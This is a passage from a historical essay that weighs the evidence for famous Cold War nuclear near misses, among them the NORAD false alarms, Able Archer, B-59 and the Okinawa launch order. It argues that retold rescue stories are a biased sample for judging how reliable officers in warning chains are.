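The alarm of 9 November is much better documented than the call. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote Carter an account of it. Odom (1979) forwarded this account in *NORAD False Alarm*, commenting that it added very little to what Brzezinski had already told the president. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the display was false, and they properly began the alert procedure. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would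 have included the president. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed things that did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display.

Brown wrote that the officers firmly judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. By then, ten fighters were taking off or in the air. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president.

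Kimball and Inter Press Service both write that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. He had an obvious reason to be reassuring, but bomber crews did start their engines in the June 1980 alarm, so this detail may also come from that alarm.

Dating the call to 1980 would also remove an apparent cover-up. In November 1979, officials told the New York Times that the warning had not been urgent enough to justify notifying top leaders. The Archive's 2012 posting treats this as misleading because it assumes that Odom had woken Brzezinski. But Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of government records. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained to him that Brown's account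 made it impossible to work out what had happened. That would be an odd complaint to send someone who had taken three calls about the warning, although Brzezinski may not have told Aaron about them.

American officials also disagreed about how seriously Moscow took the alarm. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign that would exploit Carter's attitude to nuclear weapons. He worried that it could harm the coming decisions on new missiles in Europe. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets could hardly be blamed for worrying.

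Brzezinski probably did get a frightening call one night in this period, but he is the only source for how close he came to phoning Carter. Even if his story is accurate, it only partly supports the idea that human judgment stops false alarms. He asked for confirmation, which gained time, but then he believed the alarm until Odom reported what the other sensors showed.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

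On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway. In the popular version, the Russians took it for an American missile, President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase, and Russia came within minutes of retaliating.

Much of this did happen. Podvig writes that the rocket flew towards the North Pole, climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and crossed the field of view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. By all indications the system raised an alarm, and news of the launch seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar's operators, who saw a much bigger rocket than the site had launched before.

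Press reports were unreliable from the first day. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, which was impossible because Russia had none in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

The story about the briefcase began the next day, when Yeltsin said he had used his terminal to talk to the military leadership during the incident. He was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look in command. Podvig doubts the claim because no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the launch. He relies here on Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear politics who reported in 2015 on an oral history workshop about the incident. Podvig also cites a 2014 message from Blair as some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after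 the launch. Blair generally rated the danger of accidental war much higher than Podvig does, so his correction is hard to attribute to bias.

The correction relies on old memories too, since the workshop was held twenty years later, and its participants may not have known everything that happened in the president's office. But Yeltsin made a specific claim about a network that links several senior officials, and one would expect at least one of the other officials to have backed it up.

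Podvig argues that even if Yeltsin did use the terminal, the leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command at that stage, and no account suggests that they did.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. In the popular version, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first.

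The story's best-known early source is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He warned the British at the time and published his account around 1990. He could describe the alarming telegrams that Moscow sent to its London station, but he was not present when officials in Moscow decided to send them.

American intelligence officials had argued about this well before the public did. In 1984, an official estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House, attacked that conclusion in a secret report and warned that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The report, which the government released in 2015, cited unusual Soviet military activity, and documents released later gave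 more evidence of it. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, by Jones and Hoffman, reports that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany stood ready around the clock with nuclear weapons aboard. According to the American intelligence records, the alert included "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons".

The historian Simon Miles, however, argued in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, that the idea that the exercise nearly caused a war is a myth. He drew on archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries and found that Soviet and allied intelligence had followed the exercise and understood what it was.

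The two sides disagree more about what Soviet leaders believed than about what Soviet forces did. Bombs could have been loaded onto aircraft because the leadership expected an attack, or because generals who knew they were watching an exercise took precautions, as generals on both sides often did. Andropov, who was gravely ill and died three months later, left no known account of what he thought. The alert isn't good evidence that anyone in Moscow was about to order an attack, but it was dangerous whatever Soviet leaders believed, because armed aircraft at a few minutes' readiness leave less time to correct a mistake.

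This episode also involved a human decision. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The 1990 report praised his restraint but attributed it to instinct rather than good information. His choice is better documented than Arkhipov's or Bassett's below, but the Soviet activity was real, so he had to judge how to respond to it rather than whether to reject a false alarm.

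### Submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. In the popular version, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire a nuclear torpedo, which required three officers to agree, and two did but the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board, is the source for the order to prepare the torpedo. His account appeared in a Russian book in 2002 and became famous that October, when the director of the National Security Archive told a conference in Havana that Arkhipov had saved the world. In Orlov's account, Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, lost his temper and ordered the torpedo made ready. He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.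 Arkhipov may well have calmed him, but Orlov described no vote, and people who retold the story added the lone veto.

Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the Archive, examined the Russian evidence in a 2005 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Savitsky and Arkhipov were both dead by then, so she drew on the recollections of captains from the other submarines in the group. These captains knew the boats, the orders and the men but had not been on B-59, and some of them doubted Orlov's story.

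In 2022 the Archive published an account Arkhipov gave in 1997, a year before he died. In it he described a different moment of danger, after the submarine had surfaced. An American aircraft flew low over the conning tower, dazzled the men there with searchlights and fired close to the submarine. Arkhipov thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and ordered an urgent dive, after which nobody on board would have doubted that war had begun.

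Both accounts describe a crew that could have believed it was under attack, but they differ on when the danger came. Arkhipov's account therefore makes Orlov's more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the order that Orlov said he heard. American naval records confirm the pursuit, the explosions and the surfacing, but the sailors who kept those records did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

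It is easier to establish that the crew physically could have used the torpedo. Podvig writes that the Soviet military handed naval weapons over to a ship's crew when the ship deployed with them, and that Soviet nuclear weapons did not yet have locks that required a code from outside. Savitsky had the weapon on board, while Petrov sat three levels below the command centre that could start a response. So B-59 may have been closer to nuclear use than the 1983 false alarm, even though the vote is doubtful.

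### The launch order on Okinawa, October 1962

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the Okinawa story in October 2015. Its source was John Bordne, who had been a young airman in one of the island's nuclear cruise missile crews. He said that in the early hours of 28 October 1962 a routine radio message to the crews ended with a coded order to launch, and that the codes matched. In his account, his commander, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because American forces weren't at their highest alert level and because most of his missiles had targets outside the Soviet Union. Bassett stalled and demanded that headquarters either raise the alert or cancel the order, and headquarters cancelled it.

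Bassett died in 2011. Other veterans of the missile unit told the American military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* in late 2015 that it never happened, and that the procedures would not have allowed it. Nobody has published a document that records the order. The US government has since acknowledged that it kept nuclear weapons on Okinawa in those years, which supports the account's setting but not its claim that the order was given.

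Bordne described an order that went to several sites and an officer who later faced a court-martial for sending it. Dozens of people should have known, and there should be paperwork. So the silence counts against his account more than it would if he had described something only his own crew could have seen, which a veteran who wasn't on duty that night could easily have missed. Secrecy may explain some of the silence, but people have talked freely about other secrets of the same crisis.

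### The sources side by side

| Episode | Detail that made it famous | First public source | Witnesses to that detail | Records from the time | What is left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD exercise data, 1979 | Brzezinski a minute from calling Carter | Gates's memoir, 1996 | Brzezinski | Detailed for the alarm, none published for the call | A real alarm that officers rejected within minutes, and a call on an uncertain date |
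| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yeltsin used his nuclear terminal | Yeltsin, a day later | Yeltsin | Press reports | A radar alarm that seems to have reached Moscow |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Soviet leaders expected an attack | Gordievsky, around 1990 | Nobody from the leadership | US intelligence on Soviet forces, Warsaw Pact files | A nuclear alert in East Germany, for disputed reasons |
| B-59, 1962 | Arkhipov vetoed a nuclear torpedo | Orlov, 2002, without the veto | Nobody for the veto, Orlov for the order | US naval records of the pursuit | A crew under great strain that could have fired a nuclear weapon |
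| Okinawa, 1962 | Bassett refused a launch order | Bordne, 2015 | Bordne, contradicted by other veterans | None published | Nuclear missiles on the island, and an unconfirmed story |

Only the 1979 and 1995 episodes involve a false alarm in a warning chain. The others concern an exercise, a captain under pressure and a supposed launch order, so they have less to do with whether an officer like Petrov will reject a false alarm. The strongest evidence of sound human judgment in the set is Brown's account of duty officers in November 1979 comparing a display with the sensors and seeing that the two didn't match. Brown wanted the system to look good, but the Senate investigators, who criticized it in other ways, found officers making the same kind of comparison in June 1980.

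### When corrections add danger

The record often doesn't look safer as historians learn more. Documents on the 1979 alarm show that NORAD was running test software on one of its warning computers, and the simulated attack somehow reached the live display. This is more worrying than the usual but incorrect explanation that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. His command had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, and officials had refused because of the cost. Brown told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer without advance warning. That may have been true of this one fault, but the same warning system raised more false alarms within seven months.

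One of those, on 28 May 1980, was missing from the public record until the National Security Archive revealed it in 2012, though Brown had mentioned it in a top-secret memorandum to Carter. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper by a NORAD officer, calls it a small version of what happened on 3 June. The system had therefore shown signs of the fault six days before bomber crews ran to their aircraft. The May alarm is also absent from Hart and Goldwater's list of the occasions in 1979 and 1980 when officers convened a threat assessment conference, so an alarm could evidently stay below that level and still be an early sign of something worse.

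Declassification can also make a known incident look more serious. Hart and Goldwater gave the alarm of 3 October 1979 a single short entry about a radar and a rocket body. Odom's memorandum added that a White House official had thought for several minutes that a warhead was about to land, and that duty officers had considered bringing in Brzezinski and the secretary of defence. Hart and Goldwater also list a detection of a real launch in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. The system projected an unusual threat area for one of them.

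The Soviet Union had similar false alarms. In January 1978, a senior party official visited a radar site in the Far East, and the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode as a demonstration. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff before the early-warning army's command centre called it off, with about seven minutes left before the imaginary missiles were due to land. The incident closely resembles the NORAD alarm of the following year, but no one like Brzezinski told the story. In March 1979, the Soviet system treated the track of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Podvig takes both cases from Russian histories and notes that neither alarm set off the launch procedure.

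Closer study of a famous near miss usually shows that its hero played a smaller part, or that leaders were further from a launch, than the story claims. But newly opened archives tend to reveal more alarms. In terms of the expected number of launches, *n* × *h* × *L*, the corrections often suggest a smaller *L*, the chance that an accepted alarm leads to a launch, while the new alarms raise *n*. A reader who followed only the corrections would underestimate the risk.

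### What one late witness can establish

Several of these stories depend on one person speaking years afterwards. Such a witness can be good evidence for what they saw or did, especially if other people can check the surrounding details. Orlov was on B-59, American ships were dropping explosives around it, and it carried a nuclear torpedo. These confirmed details make his account much more useful than one from someone whose presence nobody could confirm.

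Memory is less reliable for dates and sequences. People remember that a call frightened them long after they have forgotten which month it came in, and they fill the gaps with what they have since read. Brzezinski could be right about the call but wrong about its date and cause. Ten books that describe the call still rely on one witness, and if they agree on a date, it may have been copied from one to another.

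A rough calculation shows how much one person's account should change a reader's estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mistaken launch order on Okinawa seemed to be 1 in 100 before Bordne spoke, and that his account is 20 times as likely to appear if the order was real as if it was not. His account then raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17 per cent. If the other veterans' denials are four times as likely if there was no order, the odds fall to 5 to 99, or about 5 per cent. A different starting estimate will give a different answer. But even if the account is probably false, it can deserve to be taken seriously, and a 5 per cent chance that crews received a valid order to fire nuclear missiles by mistake would be a good reason to open the files.

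Even an honest witness cannot report what would have happened in different circumstances. Orlov could hear Savitsky order the torpedo made ready, but even Savitsky might not have known whether he would have fired it if Arkhipov had been on another submarine.

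## Which human decisions get retold

People mostly retell near misses in which somebody made a good decision, so the familiar stories are a poor sample of the decisions officers have made. Even if every famous rescue happened as told, the rescues would not show how officers usually respond to a false alarm. The third premise depends on evidence of the usual response, because it treats the 1983 false alarm as typical of human judgment in warning chains.

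This is selection on the outcome, which social scientists call selection on the dependent variable. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that choosing cases by how they ended gives only half the information needed. Someone who studies only successes can learn what they have in common, but not whether the failures had it too.

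Her main example is economic growth. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept trade unions weak, and many scholars concluded that weak unions helped. Geddes scored labour repression across a much wider set of developing countries and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth. In the wider set it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries had repressed their unions as often as fast-growing ones.

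The nuclear case is harder to correct because every Cold War warning chain included people, which leaves no chains without people for comparison. The choice of outcome also matters. In their 1996 article *Insights and Pitfalls*, David Collier and James Mahoney warn that arguments about selection bias sometimes stall over disagreements about the dependent variable. Every alarm on record ended without nuclear war, but the cases do vary if the outcome is how an officer interpreted a particular alarm, and researchers can then look for cases that popular accounts leave out.

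Geddes thought studies of chosen cases were still good for working out how something happens and for suggesting causes. Petrov's story, for example, suggests that officers are more likely to doubt an alarm when the equipment is new and the supposed attack is oddly small, but it can't show how often officers doubt alarms.

### Two empty cells

An officer who receives a warning either believes it or doesn't, and the attack is either real or not. That gives four possible results.

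| | Officer believes the warning | Officer judges it false |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | Correct warning: no cases | Missed attack: no cases |
| **No attack** | False alarm accepted | False alarm rejected, as by Petrov in 1983 |

No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so nobody in a nuclear warning chain has had to recognise a real attack. "False alarm" has therefore been the right answer to every warning of a missile attack, and a rule that always gave that answer would have matched Petrov's record.

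The sign would be useless to a commander, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *h* again be the chance that an assessor accepts a false alarm, and let *m* be the chance that the same assessor dismisses a real attack. When the assessor reports a false alarm, the strength of that report as evidence is

(1 − *h*) / *m*.

If an officer rejects 90 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real attacks, dividing the first rate by the second gives a score of 9. His report of a false alarm is nine times as likely when there is no attack as when there is one. A sign that always read "false alarm" would score 1, and the commander would learn nothing from it. Petrov's record is a little evidence of how often he would reject false alarms, but nobody has data on how often he, or any other nuclear warning officer, would reject a real attack. His reasons suggest that he would have taken a report of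 hundreds of missiles more seriously, but they might also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five.

Conventional war does provide a case of a real attack dismissed as harmless. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer who took their call, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, told them not to worry, because American bombers were due from California. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Tyler reasoned much as Petrov did. He was working with a new detection system, had a harmless explanation and had no particular reason to expect an attack that morning.

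American officials thought about this risk in 1980, when a faulty computer produced three false warnings within ten days. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for recognising bad data but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. The senators asked whether the same controllers would have coped with a genuine attack just after a burst of false data. They left the question open, and correctly rejected false alarms cannot answer it, however many there are. An enemy might also send false data on purpose. Podvig, in a 2023 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, compares this to what people would now call a cyberattack, and adds that training operators to expect such a trick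 could itself distort their judgment.

### June 1980, minute by minute

Podvig's post reconstructs these alarms from Hart and Goldwater's report and from memoranda declassified since. The alarms are a useful comparison with 1983 because a single fault gave several groups of officers false information, and every group doubted it.

Four American command posts handled missile warning: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and an alternate centre in Maryland. NORAD tested its lines to the other three by continuously sending them a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip began randomly changing some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of their system's outgoing messages. The other posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that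 watched for submarine-launched missiles, and these showed no launches.

On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate centre's display showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference. The next failure, on 3 June, lasted half an hour. The times below are early morning, Washington time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
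| 2:27 | Its duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The display clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, the lowest of three levels |
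| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people |
| 2:51 | The airborne command post of Pacific Command takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

Shortly after the first conference began, a display showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed, but the officers reading it could tell that they had not.

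At 2:49 the duty officer raised the level of the conference, which was odd because, according to Hart and Goldwater, every command post was by then convinced that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The senators say the officer did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous" and asks why nobody ended the incident much earlier. The higher level, a threat assessment conference, set off steps to protect American forces, which is why the Pacific aircraft took off. In the senators' version, those steps began after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The president's airborne command post had also taxied into position near Washington, but a senior officer held it there.

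The false alarm recurred three days later, after NORAD had put its computers back into their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. NORAD had also installed a program to detect any repeat, but it did not detect this one at once. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and two minutes later the crews were again starting their engines. This time the Pentagon's officers ended their conference within four minutes of the first false display. Strategic Air Command continued its alert for another 13 minutes.

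Brown told Carter that the human safeguards had "worked well", and Hart and Goldwater thought that the human part of the system had corrected the mechanical part. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". These views conflict less than they seem to, because Brown and the senators were judging the officers' beliefs, while Podvig was judging the officers' actions. The officers suspected a false alarm almost from the start. Yet they twice sent bomber crews to start their engines, and once called a higher-level conference about an attack that none of them thought was happening.

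The engine starts may have involved little judgment. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack, and Brown explained that the command did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater defended the step as prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to reverse. Their defence is fair for 3 June but harder to accept for 6 June, when officers already knew that the system was producing nonsense. After the second alarm, new instructions required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the crews. Podvig suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the machine might have helped.

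The formula for the expected number of launches, *n* × *h* × *L*, doesn't account for this problem. It treats each alarm as either accepted or rejected, but in June 1980 officers rejected an alarm and their procedures continued as if they hadn't.

### Officers who believed the warning

Some officers did believe false alarms were real, and few people have heard of them. The clearest case comes from Alan Phillips's list, *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*. Phillips, a physician and disarmament campaigner, relied heavily on Scott Sagan's history *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

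Just before nine in the morning on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators became confused and told NORAD by telephone that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted all its forces. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not working. The alarm ended when 9:02 passed, nobody reported an explosion and the operators worked out their mistake.

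This is nearly the reverse of what happened in 1983. The operators, like Petrov, were at the bottom of their country's warning chain, but they reported a false attack as real, and in a far worse crisis. No launch followed. This slightly favours Podvig's view that confirming an alarm need not lead to war, though a single missile minutes from impact was a much weaker provocation than the five in Petrov's alarm. Later the same day, operators at a new radar site in Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake.

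In another episode, two people reacted differently to the same false warning. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning that a Soviet attack was imminent: two telephone calls a minute apart, with only breathing on the line. The calls came in November 1962, after the KGB had arrested him. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study of near misses, recounts that Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence's Moscow station, guessed what had happened and did not tell London. Penkovsky's CIA handler also received the signal and reported it to his superiors. The study's findings on individual judgment mention Cowell but not the handler. Yet if Penkovsky had still been free, Cowell would have kept a genuine warning of nuclear attack from his government.

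People can also cause the false alarms that others have to reject. According to Podvig, a commander set off the Soviet alarm of January 1978 with a demonstration for a party official, without telling the division or the army beforehand. The army's command centre deserves credit for calling off the alarm, but a human decision had caused it. The Moorestown alarm began with a test tape, and the alarm of 6 June 1980 may have come from NORAD's attempt to reproduce an earlier alarm. Human error therefore affects *n*, the number of false alarms, as well as *h*.

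### Airliners taken for attackers

Misjudgments in air defence are much harder to overlook, because they leave wreckage and bereaved families. Three of them killed 735 people between them.

The Soviet controllers who ordered the destruction of Korean Air Lines flight 007 on 1 September 1983 had many chances to recognise it. The Boeing 747 flew a slow, predictable path over Soviet territory for hundreds of miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*. American intercepts showed that the Soviets believed it was a spy plane. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid describes their air defence that night as "something bordering on chaos", with poorly directed fighters and faulty radar data. Some doubt about the aircraft's identity remained, but the plane was about to leave Soviet airspace and the controllers made no exhaustive effort to resolve it.

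The official investigation into the USS Vincennes incident points to crew error, though Kania used the case as an example of people trusting a machine too much. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the Iranian airliner was diving towards the ship from outside the normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Pentagon sources told Time, in *blaming men not machines*, that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to their captain. On this account, the ship's equipment had tracked the aircraft correctly.

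The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Crowe said afterwards that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The captain was therefore treating the aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise, while Petrov started from the opposite assumption. The Americans had a reason to assume hostility, because a year earlier another of their ships in the Gulf, the USS Stark, had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet and lost 37 sailors.

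On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iranian investigators later said the crew had not realigned its radar after moving it, mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without permission from its superiors.

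These crews had a harder job than Petrov in some respects, because something really was in the sky and they had to identify it. Two of the three could also fire on their own authority or did so anyway, whereas a nuclear warning officer can only report. The shootdowns don't give an error rate, because they are selected on the outcome, and nobody writes about the airliners that crews examined and left alone. But each crew or command expected trouble, had little time and took an ambiguous track for the enemy. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and an officer in the middle of a shooting war might find that harder to believe.

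### How the lists are made

Most people who generalise about near misses work from a list, and each list has its own way of letting cases in.

Phillips, who wrote his list in 1997 and revised it in 2002, chose incidents that he could easily imagine escalating if people had been less careful or another accident had happened at the same time. Because he selected for danger, the list can include operators who made mistakes as well as those who corrected them. In one entry, a guard in Duluth shot at a bear climbing a fence and set off sabotage alarms across the region. Someone had wired the alarm at a Wisconsin base wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The aircraft were starting down the runway when someone raced out in a car and signalled them to stop.

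Nearly all of Phillips's cases are American, although he assumed the Soviets had as many. He expected many incidents to stay hidden because people want to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation. These motives lead people to hide errors more than rescues. Phillips mentions Petrov only in the introduction, where he gives the wrong date and repeats the popular version, in which Petrov withheld the alarm.

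Lewis and colleagues chose 13 cases, from 1962 to 2002, in which misjudgment or misperception had nearly led to nuclear use. They were especially interested in how prudent judgment prevented it. For that reason they left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, where they thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven the escalation. They also excluded weapons accidents. This selection suits a study of judgment, but because of it the list can't show how much judgment usually contributes. They warn that their list is incomplete, that there may be many more cases that aren't publicly known, and that people responsible for errors are unlikely to discuss them in public.

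They are less careful about giving credit. One chapter places Brzezinski's night-time call in June 1980. Another treats it as part of the 1979 alarm and suggests that his one-minute delay in telling Carter may have been crucial. By his own account, Brzezinski believed the attack was real, so the second chapter uses a case in which a person believed a false alarm as an example of helpful human conduct. They also write that one could see Petrov's report as negligent, since he wasn't certain the alarm was false. They define prudent judgment partly as recognising what one doesn't know. That definition is sensible and doesn't depend on outcomes, but the individual decisions they give as examples all turned out well.

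The claim grew stronger as it was retold. The original study said in 2014 that individual decisions had "on several occasions saved the day", and the Taipei Times (2014) quoted the line before describing any of the cases. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) then published a version for general readers, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*. When Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) summarised the original study for Chatham House in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, they wrote that human judgment had "frequently" averted nuclear incidents. A list of cases can support "on several occasions", but "frequently" is a claim about a rate, and nobody had counted the alarms. Unal and colleagues picked three cases for close study, including Petrov's, and set aside the debate over whether such incidents were close calls as not pertinent to their analysis. That is reasonable in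 a study of how people think under pressure, but it means the cases can't show that people usually get it right.

Prizes narrow the selection further, because a prize for preventing disaster can only go to someone in the bottom right cell of the table. The Association of World Citizens honoured Petrov at the United Nations in 2006, and he received the Dresden peace prize in 2013. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with catastrophic risks, gave its first annual award to Arkhipov's family on 27 October 2017 and its second to Petrov's family on 26 September 2018, each on the anniversary of the incident. Anniversaries also give journalists a reason to retell the same story every year, while nobody marks one for the Moorestown operators. Repeated accounts of Petrov's decision are still evidence about only one alarm.

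### How far a rescue story should shift belief

In the earlier example, careful officers accept 1 false alarm in 100 and careless ones accept half. If a reader thought the two kinds equally likely, and writers retold every decision with the same probability, one story of a rescue would raise the reader's confidence that officers are careful from 50 to 66 per cent.

Now suppose that writers are *k* times as likely to retell a rescue as an error. The chance that any given story is about a rescue becomes

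*k*(1 − *h*) / [*k*(1 − *h*) + *h*].

When *k* is 50, rescues make up 99.98 per cent of the stories if officers are careful and 98.04 per cent if they are careless. One rescue story therefore favours careful officers by only 1.02 to 1 and raises the reader's confidence that officers are careful from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Even twenty rescues, each from a different alarm, would raise it only to about 60 per cent, though they would have made the reader practically certain if writers had retold everything equally.

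An error that does get retold is much stronger evidence. On the same figures, one such story favours careless officers by 97 to 1, and it would take more than 230 rescue stories to cancel it. Moorestown still doesn't prove that American radar crews believed half of what they saw, because the value of *k* is invented and real officers surely fall somewhere between the two groups. The calculation also assumes that the reader hears stories one at a time, without knowing how many alarms there were. A complete count of good and bad decisions in some period would remove the need to guess *k*.

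### Thirty command centres

A small count of this kind exists, and it favours human judgment. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. The order apparently went to the central command post and to the armies and divisions below it, about thirty centres. One division obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure, according to Podvig, who takes the case from Yarynich's book on nuclear command.

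The account covers everyone who received the message, including the one centre that got it wrong, so these officers were not selected for having decided well. One acceptance in thirty is about 3 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.1 to 17 per cent. The range would be wider if the centres consulted one another, and they may well have. The message was also an order to raise readiness, not a report of incoming missiles, and an unexplained order in peacetime may be easier to doubt. Even so, the account is better evidence for the third premise than Petrov's story is.

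It also shows that the same error rate can be harmless or dangerous depending on how the posts are connected. If thirty centres each have a 1 in 30 chance of obeying a mistaken order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one obeys is 64 per cent. If three posts with the same independent error rate form a chain, and each must accept a false alarm before passing it on, the chance that all three accept it is 1 in 27,000. In real warning chains the chance is higher, because officers at different levels often rely on the same faulty data.

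According to Podvig, one reason Soviet officers were so hard to fool is that they knew their warning equipment was unreliable and tended to read ambiguous signals as malfunctions. Some of the credit people give to human judgment is therefore due to the poor equipment, and the same officers might have believed more false alarms from equipment they trusted.

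## How many alarms there were

A full count like that of the thirty Soviet command centres is rare. Usually the public knows about a few mistakes and rescues but not about the alarms that officers dealt with and forgot, so the total needed to calculate an error rate is missing. The Moorestown radar crew's mistake suggests an error rate of one in ten if American officers handled ten false alarms in the early 1960s, but one in a thousand if they handled a thousand.

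### What NORAD counted

The best public count is American and covers conferences rather than alarms. It includes all three levels: missile display conferences, threat assessment conferences and, at the top, missile attack conferences, which would have included the president.

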